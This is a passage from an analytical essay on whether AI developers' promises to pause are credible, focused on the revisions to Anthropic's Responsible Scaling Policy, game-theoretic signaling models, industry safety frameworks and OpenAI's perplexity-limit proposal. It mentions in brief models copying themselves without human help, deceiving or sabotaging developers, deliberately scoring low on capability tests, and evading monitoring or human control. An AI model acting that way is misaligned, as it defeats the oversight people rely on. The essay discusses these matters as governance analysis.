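So a company's audience may learn more from an act the company didn't intend as a message than from one it did. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), Sarita Rosenstock examined how AI developers show that their work benefits society. She argued that anything a company visibly does can serve as a signal, and that a statement of good intentions carries no information unless the companies that make it actually behave better. She also warned against assuming that a misleading signal is a deliberate lie. OpenAI could have written the system card in good faith and still have left people with the wrong impression, or with none.

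Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat on OpenAI's board when it came out, and Altman reportedly objected to it. The comparison can still be disputed on its merits. Anthropic could have ended the delay at any time, so it was the kind of installment cost that needs something else to support it. The delay also failed to prevent a race. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, which relied on unnamed people, rumors of Anthropic's project led Altman in mid-November 2022 to order the launch of a chatbot as quickly as possible. OpenAI had been considering a launch the following March, but ChatGPT came out on 30 November. Altman had apparently heard that Anthropic had a chatbot, and if he also heard that the company was holding it back, this did not reassure him.

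It is hard to say how much Anthropic thought it was giving up. Daily Sabah reported that the company spent about three years catching up with OpenAI, which would make the delay very expensive. But a cost is evidence of sincerity only if the company expected it, and even OpenAI had not planned for ChatGPT to become the fastest-growing consumer application in history. If Anthropic expected to lose a few months of modest sales, it made a much smaller sacrifice than it can now claim.

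In April 2026 Anthropic combined the two signals by publishing a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview and withholding the model from the public because of its hacking abilities, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. It gave selected partners access so that they could strengthen their defenses first. The document was at least consistent with the company's behavior, a consistency CSET had found lacking at OpenAI.

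### When a liar has more to gain

The pause example assumed that being believed is worth the same to both developers. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) studied a case in which the insincere party values it much more. They asked how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. If it fails, they may attack first.

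In the model, America knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its adversary does not. America sends a signal, and the adversary then either attacks, which harms both sides, or waits. If it waits, America gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Only an aggressive America would benefit from doing so.

Sunk costs can't make America's promise of restraint believable in this model. Suppose America would lose 5 from a war and, if it were aggressive, gain 20 from exploiting its advantage. A restrained America would accept a sunk cost of up to 5 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would accept up to 25, because it would avoid the war and also gain the 20. The adversary therefore learns nothing from seeing America accept the cost. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

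Tying hands can work, but only if the penalty for exploiting the advantage is at least as large as the gain, which is 20 here. Even an aggressive America would then hold back, so the adversary wouldn't need to know which America it faced. Patell and Guest doubted that damage to a country's reputation could ever be a large enough penalty. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and a country that dominated the world might not care what other countries thought.

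They considered reducible costs more promising. For instance, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, knowing that its hosts could seize or destroy them if it broke its promise. This would avoid having to decide when to return a deposit, since the chips could stay there indefinitely. It would still be hard to agree on how many chips were enough, and an aggressive United States might try to take them back by force.

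Patell and Guest also discussed "foreclosure guarantees", which are close to Schelling's idea. Under such a guarantee, the United States would make its AI impossible or very difficult to misuse, perhaps by building systems that lack the dangerous abilities or refuse to use them. Nobody knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. Adversaries would have to verify both how the known systems behave and that no secret ones exist. A system that is safe in itself might still help invent a weapon or build a successor without the same limits.

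An AI company's promise to hold back particular abilities would mean little if its engineers could train a replacement model without those limits. For example, a developer might guarantee that its current model can't design a more capable one, but the guarantee would have to cover every later model too. Patell and Guest thought this would be extremely difficult and possibly dangerous, since people might lock in the wrong behavior.

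The rest of their argument needs more care when applied to companies. They studied promises about how a country would use powerful AI and explicitly set aside promises not to develop it, the kind a pause involves. A company is also easier to punish than a country with a decisive advantage. It can't send an army to recover a deposit, and it still needs customers, employees and the protection of the courts. Being disbelieved is also less dangerous for a company, because its rivals will respond by racing rather than going to war.

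Sunk costs can make a company's promise believable. If being believed brings a developer only recruits and customers, it is worth about as much to a sincere developer as to an insincere one, and a long enough pause can distinguish them. If being believed also makes rivals slow down, it is worth most to a developer that plans to race past them. Rivals therefore have more reason to doubt a pause the more they would slow down if they believed it.

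Two of Patell and Guest's warnings apply well to AI developers' promises. One, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that looks large today may look trivial once whoever made the promise has become much more powerful. A developer that would lose a billion dollars by breaking its promise has a strong reason to keep it now, but may barely notice the loss if its next model multiplies its revenue.

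Their other warning, the type shift problem, is that the sender's intentions can change, often because different people are in charge. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that three people had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and its chief futurist, Joshua Achiam. The third, Sandhini Agarwal, had led safety teams there. An outsider who trusted OpenAI's promises because of people like these would have less reason to trust them afterward, even if the promises stayed the same.

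Patell and Guest were more hopeful about cases where the adversary is unsure whether America will get a decisive advantage or would want to exploit it. The adversary then needs only enough reassurance not to attack, and several weak signals together might provide that. The same should be true of a rival that is 75% sure a developer will keep its promise and needs to be 83% sure.

### When cost misleads

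An expensive pause may show only that a developer is rich. Suppose the insincere developer in the pause example has so much money that a week costs it only 0.4. It would pause for up to 12.5 weeks to be believed. If the sincere developer is running out of money and a week costs it 2, it can justify only 2.5 weeks. Anyone who trusted the developer with the longer pause would choose the wrong one. A better test is how much a developer gave up relative to what it could afford.

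A developer that is short of chips may also lose little by pausing. If it doesn't have enough to both train a new model and serve all its customers, halting training lets it sell more of what it already has. If it therefore loses only 0.2 for each week it pauses, it would pause for up to 25 weeks even if it didn't care about safety. And if the extra sales are worth more than the training, it would have paused without making any promise. Outsiders can't judge how much the developer gave up unless they know what it had planned to do and where the chips went. But publishing this would also reveal it to competitors. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* lists the tension between transparency and security among the trade-offs of costly signals.

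Restraint may even be profitable. A 2026 analysis published by Fudan University, in Shanghai, described Anthropic as building a safety narrative that strengthens its market position. If so, Anthropic's restraint is weaker evidence of its motives than it would be if the company were losing money by it. But the profit also makes Anthropic more likely to keep a promise, at least while customers keep rewarding caution. The risk is that keeping the promise could someday lose the company more customers than breaking it would.

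Once people treat long pauses as proof of sincerity, developers have a reason to schedule them for show. Rosenstock warned that a signal can lose its meaning when senders know that others reward it. The length of a pause is also a crude measure of how much safety work a company has done. Axios reported in August 2026 that Toner, like Amodei, described pacing as taking "enough time" to meet safety standards rather than as a fixed delay. She called OpenAI's pause that month a positive sign. By her standard, a company that solves a problem in three weeks has done better than one that takes eight, even though the eight-week pause in the example would be the stronger signal.

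Companies that make very large sacrifices to signal their sincerity also risk going out of business. Rosenstock noted that signals involving little sacrifice require little change in behavior, while those involving a large sacrifice may be incompatible with competing successfully. If every sincere developer paused for so long that it went out of business, only insincere developers would be left to make promises.

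A binding promise is dangerous if the facts change. A developer might commit to stop for six months when a model fails a certain test, and then discover that the test was faulty or that a reckless competitor is about to overtake it. Anthropic, which removed the pause promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, can argue that a developer needs room to respond to such things. But a developer that merely wants to get back to making money will make the same argument.

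Patell and Guest met this problem when they considered automatic penalties, such as those in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Under that agreement, a complaint of serious violations would bring United Nations sanctions back unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. If there is a way to halt such a penalty, a powerful country could use it to escape punishment, but if there is no way to halt it, a false alarm could be disastrous.

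A developer could compromise by keeping the freedom to resume training early but agreeing to lose a deposit if it did. If it then restarted, outsiders would know that restarting was worth at least the deposit to it, but not whether its reason was safety or profit.

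## Have developers kept their earlier promises?

In September 2023, Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, and before then it never declared that the time to pause had come. Whether it broke the promise depends on exactly what it promised and what it let people believe.

### The promise of 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, modeled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous organisms. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic would need security good enough to stop most criminals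 from stealing its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Before releasing one, it would also need strong protections against misuse.

Anthropic then committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outpaced its ability to provide the safeguards for the relevant level.

Anthropic's policy also set out how a pause would begin and end. Anthropic would test for dangerous abilities every three months, and every time the effective computing power behind a model grew fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning while that computing power could still grow roughly sixfold before the model reached the real danger point. If a model set off a warning and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If it found that the test had been too cautious, it could resume training, but only after updating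 the policy. If the model really was close to the next level, training would wait until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed it, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and its executives would decide whether to delete them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

Anthropic had named the activity it would pause, what would trigger the pause and the condition for starting again. This was far more specific than most of what developers said about slowing down in 2026.

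Anthropic also left itself two ways out. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as independent, as long as the company published the change before acting on it. Anthropic expected most changes to be "incremental", such as adding a new level. It made no exception for ordinary competition, but it could imagine a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It would do this only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

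Readers had good reason to take this seriously. Anthropic predicted that the level 3 requirements would be "difficult, binding constraints", perhaps within a year or two. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps the "most notable aspect" of its policy and said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

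### Revisions in 2024 and 2025

When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it left the commitment in but made it more flexible. It replaced the tests it had specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each danger threshold. It also allowed six months between rounds of testing instead of three. It dropped the sixfold margin because it didn't think anyone could yet measure it reliably.

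The revision also gave Anthropic a broader exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would be adding little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the American government to regulate. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, two researchers at GovAI, which studies AI governance, call this an "escape clause". They point out that it made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, although it appeared only in a footnote.

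At the same time, Anthropic admitted that it had not fully followed the first version. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The breaches were small, and outsiders know about them because Anthropic reported them.

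In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a more substantial promise, made in 2023, to define level 4, including the tests that would warn of it, before training any level 3 model. It said that dangerous abilities don't fall into neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On 14 May it narrowed the level 3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. About a week later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 protections.

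In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) reported that level 4 still lacked the detail Anthropic had promised. A company spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Anthropic later told Lovely that its current policy contained capability thresholds for level 4, but it had not published the detailed warning tests. Lovely asked what a commitment means if a company can go back on it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson objected that Anthropic could not change the policy at will, because changes had to go through the board.

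In both cases Anthropic changed the requirement before it applied, so the company did not violate the version in force when it released Opus 4. It gave technical reasons each time, and the timing doesn't prove the reasons were excuses. But anyone relying on the 2023 text would have expected something Anthropic did not deliver.

The same release is also some of the best evidence in Anthropic's favor. The company wasn't sure that Opus 4 had reached the level 3 threshold and could have argued that it hadn't. It put the stricter safeguards in place anyway, as a precaution.

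### What version 3.0 changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by describing itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the industry-wide recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

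A few promises to delay survived in an appendix. They apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as those able to squeeze two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. What it promises for such a model depends on its rivals:

| Situation | Before version 3.0 | Under version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause unless the required safeguards are ready | Delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead |
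| All close rivals can make a strong case for safety | Pause unless the required safeguards are ready | Delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
| A close rival can't make that case | Pause, but Anthropic may lower its safeguards if the rival's conduct poses a serious risk | No promise to delay |

Amodei himself says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have a long lead. It would also need strong evidence that every close rival was being careful. The situation in the last row is therefore the most likely, and it is the one in which Anthropic promises least. Williams and Freund say Anthropic has reversed its starting point. It used to begin with demanding safeguards that it could relax if its rivals were careless. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear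 lead.

Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards. It also promised to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally, and a "roadmap" of safety goals that it would grade itself against. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because rivals are dangerous too, it must explain that reasoning, and its board and the Trust must approve the report. Anthropic can keep all of these disclosure promises without pausing development.

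In April 2026, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, as any company is. By July, it had said in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that the appendix doesn't cover. This is a statement of intent, and Anthropic could honor it by seriously considering a pause and then deciding against one.

The July version also settled an unclear case about which models count as highly capable. The threshold is not crossed if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if Anthropic estimates that progress would be dramatically slower without AI's help. The reasoning is that Anthropic would then have grounds to expect the trend to continue rather than speed up. That may be sensible, but the remaining promises to delay depend on this threshold, and Anthropic is still revising it.

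### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. In the new policy, Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. One of its executives said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. A company whose earlier plans had proved time-inconsistent might give much the same explanation.

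In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also described three practical problems. The thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models knew enough biology to pass most quick tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. It had supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. This left Anthropic with a weak case for asking anyone else to act.

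The second problem was that the American government had come to care more about competitiveness and growth than about safety. The third was that one company might be unable to provide some future safeguards alone. A RAND report had found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have solved this by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the point of the policy.

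Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, went further and argued that the unilateral promise had been a mistake from the start. He wasn't working at Anthropic when the company made it, although he had helped develop the idea of such policies. He thinks nobody knows enough to specify, years ahead, when a pause will do good, because that depends on the politics of the moment and on whether the evidence will persuade others. He had hoped that these policies would push companies to work on safeguards and give lawmakers something to build on, and did not consider a voluntary pause a core goal.

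He also thought that the promise distorted the company's judgment. As Williams and Freund summarize the argument, crossing one of the higher thresholds would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it. The public could then get a misleading picture of the risk.

A simple calculation shows how this pressure works. Suppose a company thinks there is a probability q that its model has crossed a threshold. If it fails to declare a real crossing, it suffers a loss of H, counting whatever weight it gives to public safety. If it declares a crossing that hasn't happened, it wastes C on unnecessary safeguards or an unnecessary pause. Declaring is the better choice if qH is greater than (1 − q)C, which means

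q > C / (C + H)

If H is 10 and C is 1, the company should declare a crossing once it is more than 9% sure. If the response is a long pause and C is 90, it should wait until it is more than 90% sure. The same evidence can therefore lead to different decisions without anyone being dishonest. When the tests are as ambiguous as Anthropic says, a company facing a long pause could remain less than 90% sure for a long time.

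Anthropic's behavior is at least consistent with this. In May 2025, when the required response was manageable, it acted without being sure that the threshold had been crossed. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it published version 3.0, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. The announcement isn't evidence that the pressure changed Anthropic's answer, because crossing that threshold would have required a written safety case, not a pause, and Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

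Karnofsky's argument about the incentive is persuasive, but Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and let someone else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. The argument also makes it harder to trust a company's past findings that its models were below the threshold.

### What Anthropic broke

Critics complained mostly about what Anthropic's staff had told them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz collected several of these accounts. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic to the mast, like Odysseus. He had been asking them about an earlier assurance that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, which he thought the company had already broken. They told him that the policy, unlike that vaguer assurance, was an explicit commitment.

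Mowshowitz also quoted a public exchange in which someone objected that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said he had only meant that the policy showed where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. But the objection was about when Anthropic would pause, and conditions that the company can change don't establish that.

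Habryka's private conversations are hard to check, but Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded much of his point. Thomas wrote that the policy's first version and many staff members' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than version 3.0 reflected. He thought this showed poor judgment by himself and others, but not by Karnofsky, who he said had been consistent. He also said the policy had played some role in recruitment. Williams and Freund, who ended up fairly positive about version 3.0, also concluded that Anthropic had given the impression that the pause was binding and had failed to correct it.

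Anthropic can point out in its defense that it always reserved the right to change the policy, followed the procedure it had published, and announced the change before reaching the higher levels. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn".

On the public record, Anthropic did not break the literal terms of its promise to pause. Nobody has shown that it trained or released a model without the safeguards its policy then required. But it went against expectations it had created, and not only through staff remarks. The 2023 text led readers to expect mostly incremental changes, with a substantial loosening only in an emergency and in consultation with governments. Deleting the central commitment was not incremental, and there was no such emergency. Anthropic also did not invoke the wider escape clause of 2024, since by its own account rivals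 had not yet created the situation it feared. Instead, it used its general power to rewrite the policy, under which it could have removed any commitment.

Some people had acted on that expectation in ways they can't undo, such as by joining the company because of the policy and working there for years, or by arguing in 2023 for voluntary commitments instead of stricter laws. It is hard to know how many did. Karnofsky said he had seen few specific examples of people who made important plans because of the promise.

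### The price of candor

Mowshowitz agreed that if Anthropic wasn't going to keep its promise, it was better to say so in advance than to break it silently later. He didn't think the company should pause merely because it had once said it would, and neither did Habryka, who considered the old policy unworkable. But Mowshowitz insisted that a company must still face the consequences of having made a promise, even when it is right to break it.

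Mowshowitz read Karnofsky as treating people's anger over the broken promise as a further reason to avoid firm commitments. If companies generally responded this way, they would escape the only penalty for breaking a voluntary promise. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic now makes only statements of intent and should stop using the word "committed". He also expected the new policy to make cooperation between developers harder, because any of them could justify carrying on by pointing to a more reckless rival. He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period when doing so put it at a significant disadvantage.

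Williams and Freund considered the same facts and supported the change. They saw three options for Anthropic: pause and fall behind, keep the promise on paper and later use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred dropping it because keeping it on paper would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. But they worried that other companies, many of which had modeled their policies on Anthropic's, would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs without becoming more open in return.

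They were also less troubled that Anthropic dropped its pause promise because they had never thought the company likely to keep it. That view is reasonable, but it doesn't help Anthropic much. Even if well-informed observers already discounted the promise, it misled people who took the company at its word.

Chris Painter of METR warned that without a fixed threshold at which development stops, risk could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Under the old policy, Anthropic at least had to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, though the thresholds were vague.

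### The rest of the industry

Anthropic attracts the most criticism partly because it promised the most. Most other developers have made their promises jointly, at the request of governments, and few of those promises are about stopping.

In July 2023, the White House introduced eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights, which sixteen companies eventually signed. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, drew up a detailed scoring guide and graded the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

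A zero means that the graders found no public evidence that earned credit. A company may guard its weights well but keep its methods secret for security, while another may publish an impressive security policy and ignore it. The scores are therefore a better measure of how far outsiders can check these promises than of whether companies kept them. None of the eight commitments was about pausing, so the scores don't cover it.

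The industry came closest to a joint promise to pause in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to set thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This commitment did not depend on what rivals did. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so it can decide how much the commitment requires of it.

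Twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, have since published frontier safety frameworks, which are supposed to contain those thresholds. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded all twelve in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria based on how other dangerous industries manage risk. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. No company scored above 50% for its policy on halting development, and companies generally did not quantify the risk they would accept. So most have described abilities that would worry them without making clear when they would stop development.

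These grades measure wording, which matters because nobody can hold a company to a threshold it hasn't defined, but good wording is not enough. Anthropic was graded two months before it published version 3.0, so any credit it earned for its promise to pause was for a text it was about to replace.

Evidence about what developers have done comes mainly from journalists and watchdogs. Lovely reported that in 2025 Google DeepMind released its flagship model weeks before publishing a safety report on it. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, pointed out in May 2025 that xAI had missed its own deadline for finalizing a safety framework. xAI published one later that year.

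The Midas Project made a more serious allegation in February 2026, when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving or sabotaging its developers, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking its commitments, mainly disputing what the framework required rather than what the company had done. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model with that level of hacking ability could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not, and it acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

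### Promises that nobody had to keep

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of the AI companies, claimed that the companies have broken every promise to do something safe and expensive later "as soon as the bill comes due". The only exception he could recall was that DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, turned down higher offers for his company to get an ethics board from Google. Anthropic's level 3 safeguards look like another exception, since the company promised them in 2023 and delivered them in 2025. But Anthropic said the safeguards came at "reasonable costs", so they are weak evidence about whether it would have kept a promise that threatened its position.

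The promise to pause would have been a much harder test, but Anthropic never announced that the condition for pausing had been met. From 2023 until early 2026, a developer that fully intended to stop and one that did not would both have kept training. The absence of a pause therefore gave a rival that began 75% sure of Anthropic's sincerity no reason to become more or less sure. Even a perfect score for disclosure or wording could not have provided that evidence, because neither shows what a company will do when stopping is expensive.

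The withdrawal was more informative than the years of apparent compliance before it. Explaining the decision, Kaplan said that Anthropic "felt that it wouldn't actually help anyone" for it to stop training. Many readers believed Anthropic had promised something close to slowing down if it couldn't protect its most powerful models from theft by foreign governments, but Karnofsky didn't think it should slow down for that reason alone. Both were describing their views in 2026, and Anthropic's leaders may have felt differently in 2023. But rivals now know that the company reconsidered when the condition for stopping began to look likely, and that nothing in the policy prevented it from doing so.

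## What is a conditional promise to pause worth?

A developer that promises to pause under some condition may never have to, as Anthropic never had to under its 2023 policy. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer's next model will be dangerous enough to trigger its promise. If the model is that dangerous, the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer will admit it and, if it does, an 80% chance that it will pause. The rival should put the chance of a pause at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20%, even though it thinks the developer would probably pause after admitting the danger.

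Anyone judging such a promise should therefore ask who can observe the condition, who decides whether it has been met, and whether the developer can prevent it from being met. The answers depend on whether the condition concerns the developer's own beliefs, a measurement of its models, or its rivals' behavior.

### "We would stop"

In November 2026, Amodei gave three reasons for Anthropic to keep building AI: authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. He then wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe differently about safety, so his promise covers only the third reason.

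Nobody outside Anthropic can observe what its leaders believe, and those leaders decide whether their belief has changed. They can keep the same belief without being dishonest. Amodei argued in the same essay that the risks of AI depend on how people build it, and that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Someone who thinks this way will conclude from a dangerous model that its developer made a wrong choice and should be more careful next time. Even a serious accident would trigger the promise only if it persuaded him that nobody could build AI safely.

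Mowshowitz argued that Amodei has to believe that good management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Amodei can be sincere in this belief, and it may be true, but people need more evidence to give up a belief when their company depends on it.

Altman has described a stricter test. He told the United Nations Security Council in September that developers shouldn't train AI systems unless they could make a strong case that the systems would remain under human control (The Tribune, *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*). A developer unsure whether it can build AI safely may continue under Amodei's promise, but would have to stop under Altman's test. Altman also said that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an argument that a system is safe enough, before any reinforcement learning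 run that it expects to make a model much more capable (The Free Press Journal, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). Outsiders can examine a written argument if they get to see it, but they can't examine a developer's beliefs. The test is still weak if the company that wants to train the model also judges the argument.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that they would rather give up on superintelligence than build it and have humanity lose control of its future. OpenAI called this a commitment that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make. A company would break it only by building something that it expected to take control away from people. Very few companies would want to do that, so the commitment rules out little that they were likely to do.

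Promises of this kind have a little value because employees hear what their leaders say in private. If Anthropic's leaders told one another that AI couldn't be built safely and kept building it, an employee could expose them, and Amodei's statement would make the exposure more damaging.

### A limit on a measured capability

Outsiders can check a measurement more easily than a belief. Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on tests for particular dangers, and the results turned out to be hard to interpret. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, Pachocki proposed basing limits partly on a general measure that OpenAI already used to track pretraining.

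A language model reads text in short fragments called tokens and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Its log-perplexity on a text of N tokens is

L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower number means better predictions. Pachocki reported about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for OpenAI's recent models. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, then GPT-3.5 gave the right token a probability of about 37% on (geometric) average. A model at about 0.76, or 47%, began producing what Pachocki called groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expected more "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, or 50%, but didn't know what they would be.

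Pachocki's uncertainty is the best argument for his proposal. A developer that tests only for known dangers can miss a new one, whereas a limit on general ability applies before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. He also thought that AI might produce many improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, too quickly for work on alignment and monitoring to keep up.

Applying the same limit to every company is harder. Suppose two companies' models predict a text equally well, and each gives the whole text a log probability of −1,000. If one company's software splits the text into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,250, the first model scores 1.0 per token and the second scores 0.8, which makes the second look much more capable. This is a real problem because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, according to David Manheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits"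 for training, but* (2026). Companies could correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead, but they would also need a common text, and OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which its rivals don't have. Microsoft's AI chief also objected that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reported.

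A developer could also obey a perplexity limit while making its models more capable in other ways. Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI made most of its progress between them after pretraining, largely by building reasoning models, so a limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have stopped almost none of that progress. Pachocki acknowledged this weakness and proposed using "other measurements" too, but the companies would have to agree on those as well.

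Some developers might cheat. A company could choose a test text that is hard to predict, to make its model seem further from the limit. AI Futures Project warned that companies might train their models to do badly on tests of general capability, although it thought auditors could probably catch this. The auditors could train the model on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appeared, and use AI to search the company's research for signs of cheating.

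Pachocki's example of the progress in monitoring that would let developers pass the limit was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Rosario (2026) noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* that he didn't say what the first limit should be or when it would take effect. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman proposed two principles. The first is to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on how well people can monitor the models. OpenAI admitted that interpreting such standards would take some judgment, but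 did not say who would interpret them.

Amodei's proposed law would settle that question. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency could set capability thresholds and block companies from training or releasing models that exceed them unless safety improves to match. He gave no values for these thresholds either, but the law would let an outsider stop Anthropic's training, while his own promise leaves that decision to Anthropic.

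### If rivals slow down too

Anthropic made a conditional promise on 4 June 2026, when its Anthropic Institute published an essay about AI that could design its own successor. The institute wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other companies near the frontier did the same and could prove it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, took this as a market leader saying it was prepared to halt its most lucrative work.

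The wording is weaker than that. "Expect" makes the sentence a forecast of Anthropic's own behavior, and Anthropic could slow down slightly instead of pausing. It would also judge for itself which companies were near the frontier and whether it had enough proof that they had slowed.

The essay set stricter conditions for a credible pause. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic offered the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American. Anthropic could prevent an agreement by insisting that an unwilling country join or by refusing to let rivals inspect its work, though it can't make those rivals keep training.

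Three years earlier, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had raised the similar possibility that developers could collectively agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year, backed by a new international organization. Altman has since put more emphasis on pacing than on a pause, and wrote in September 2026 that by pacing "we do not mean 'stopping'". The technology writer Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for Amodei's September plan. Rivals can infer from an endorsement like this that Google might join an agreement, but not what Google would do if they slowed down.

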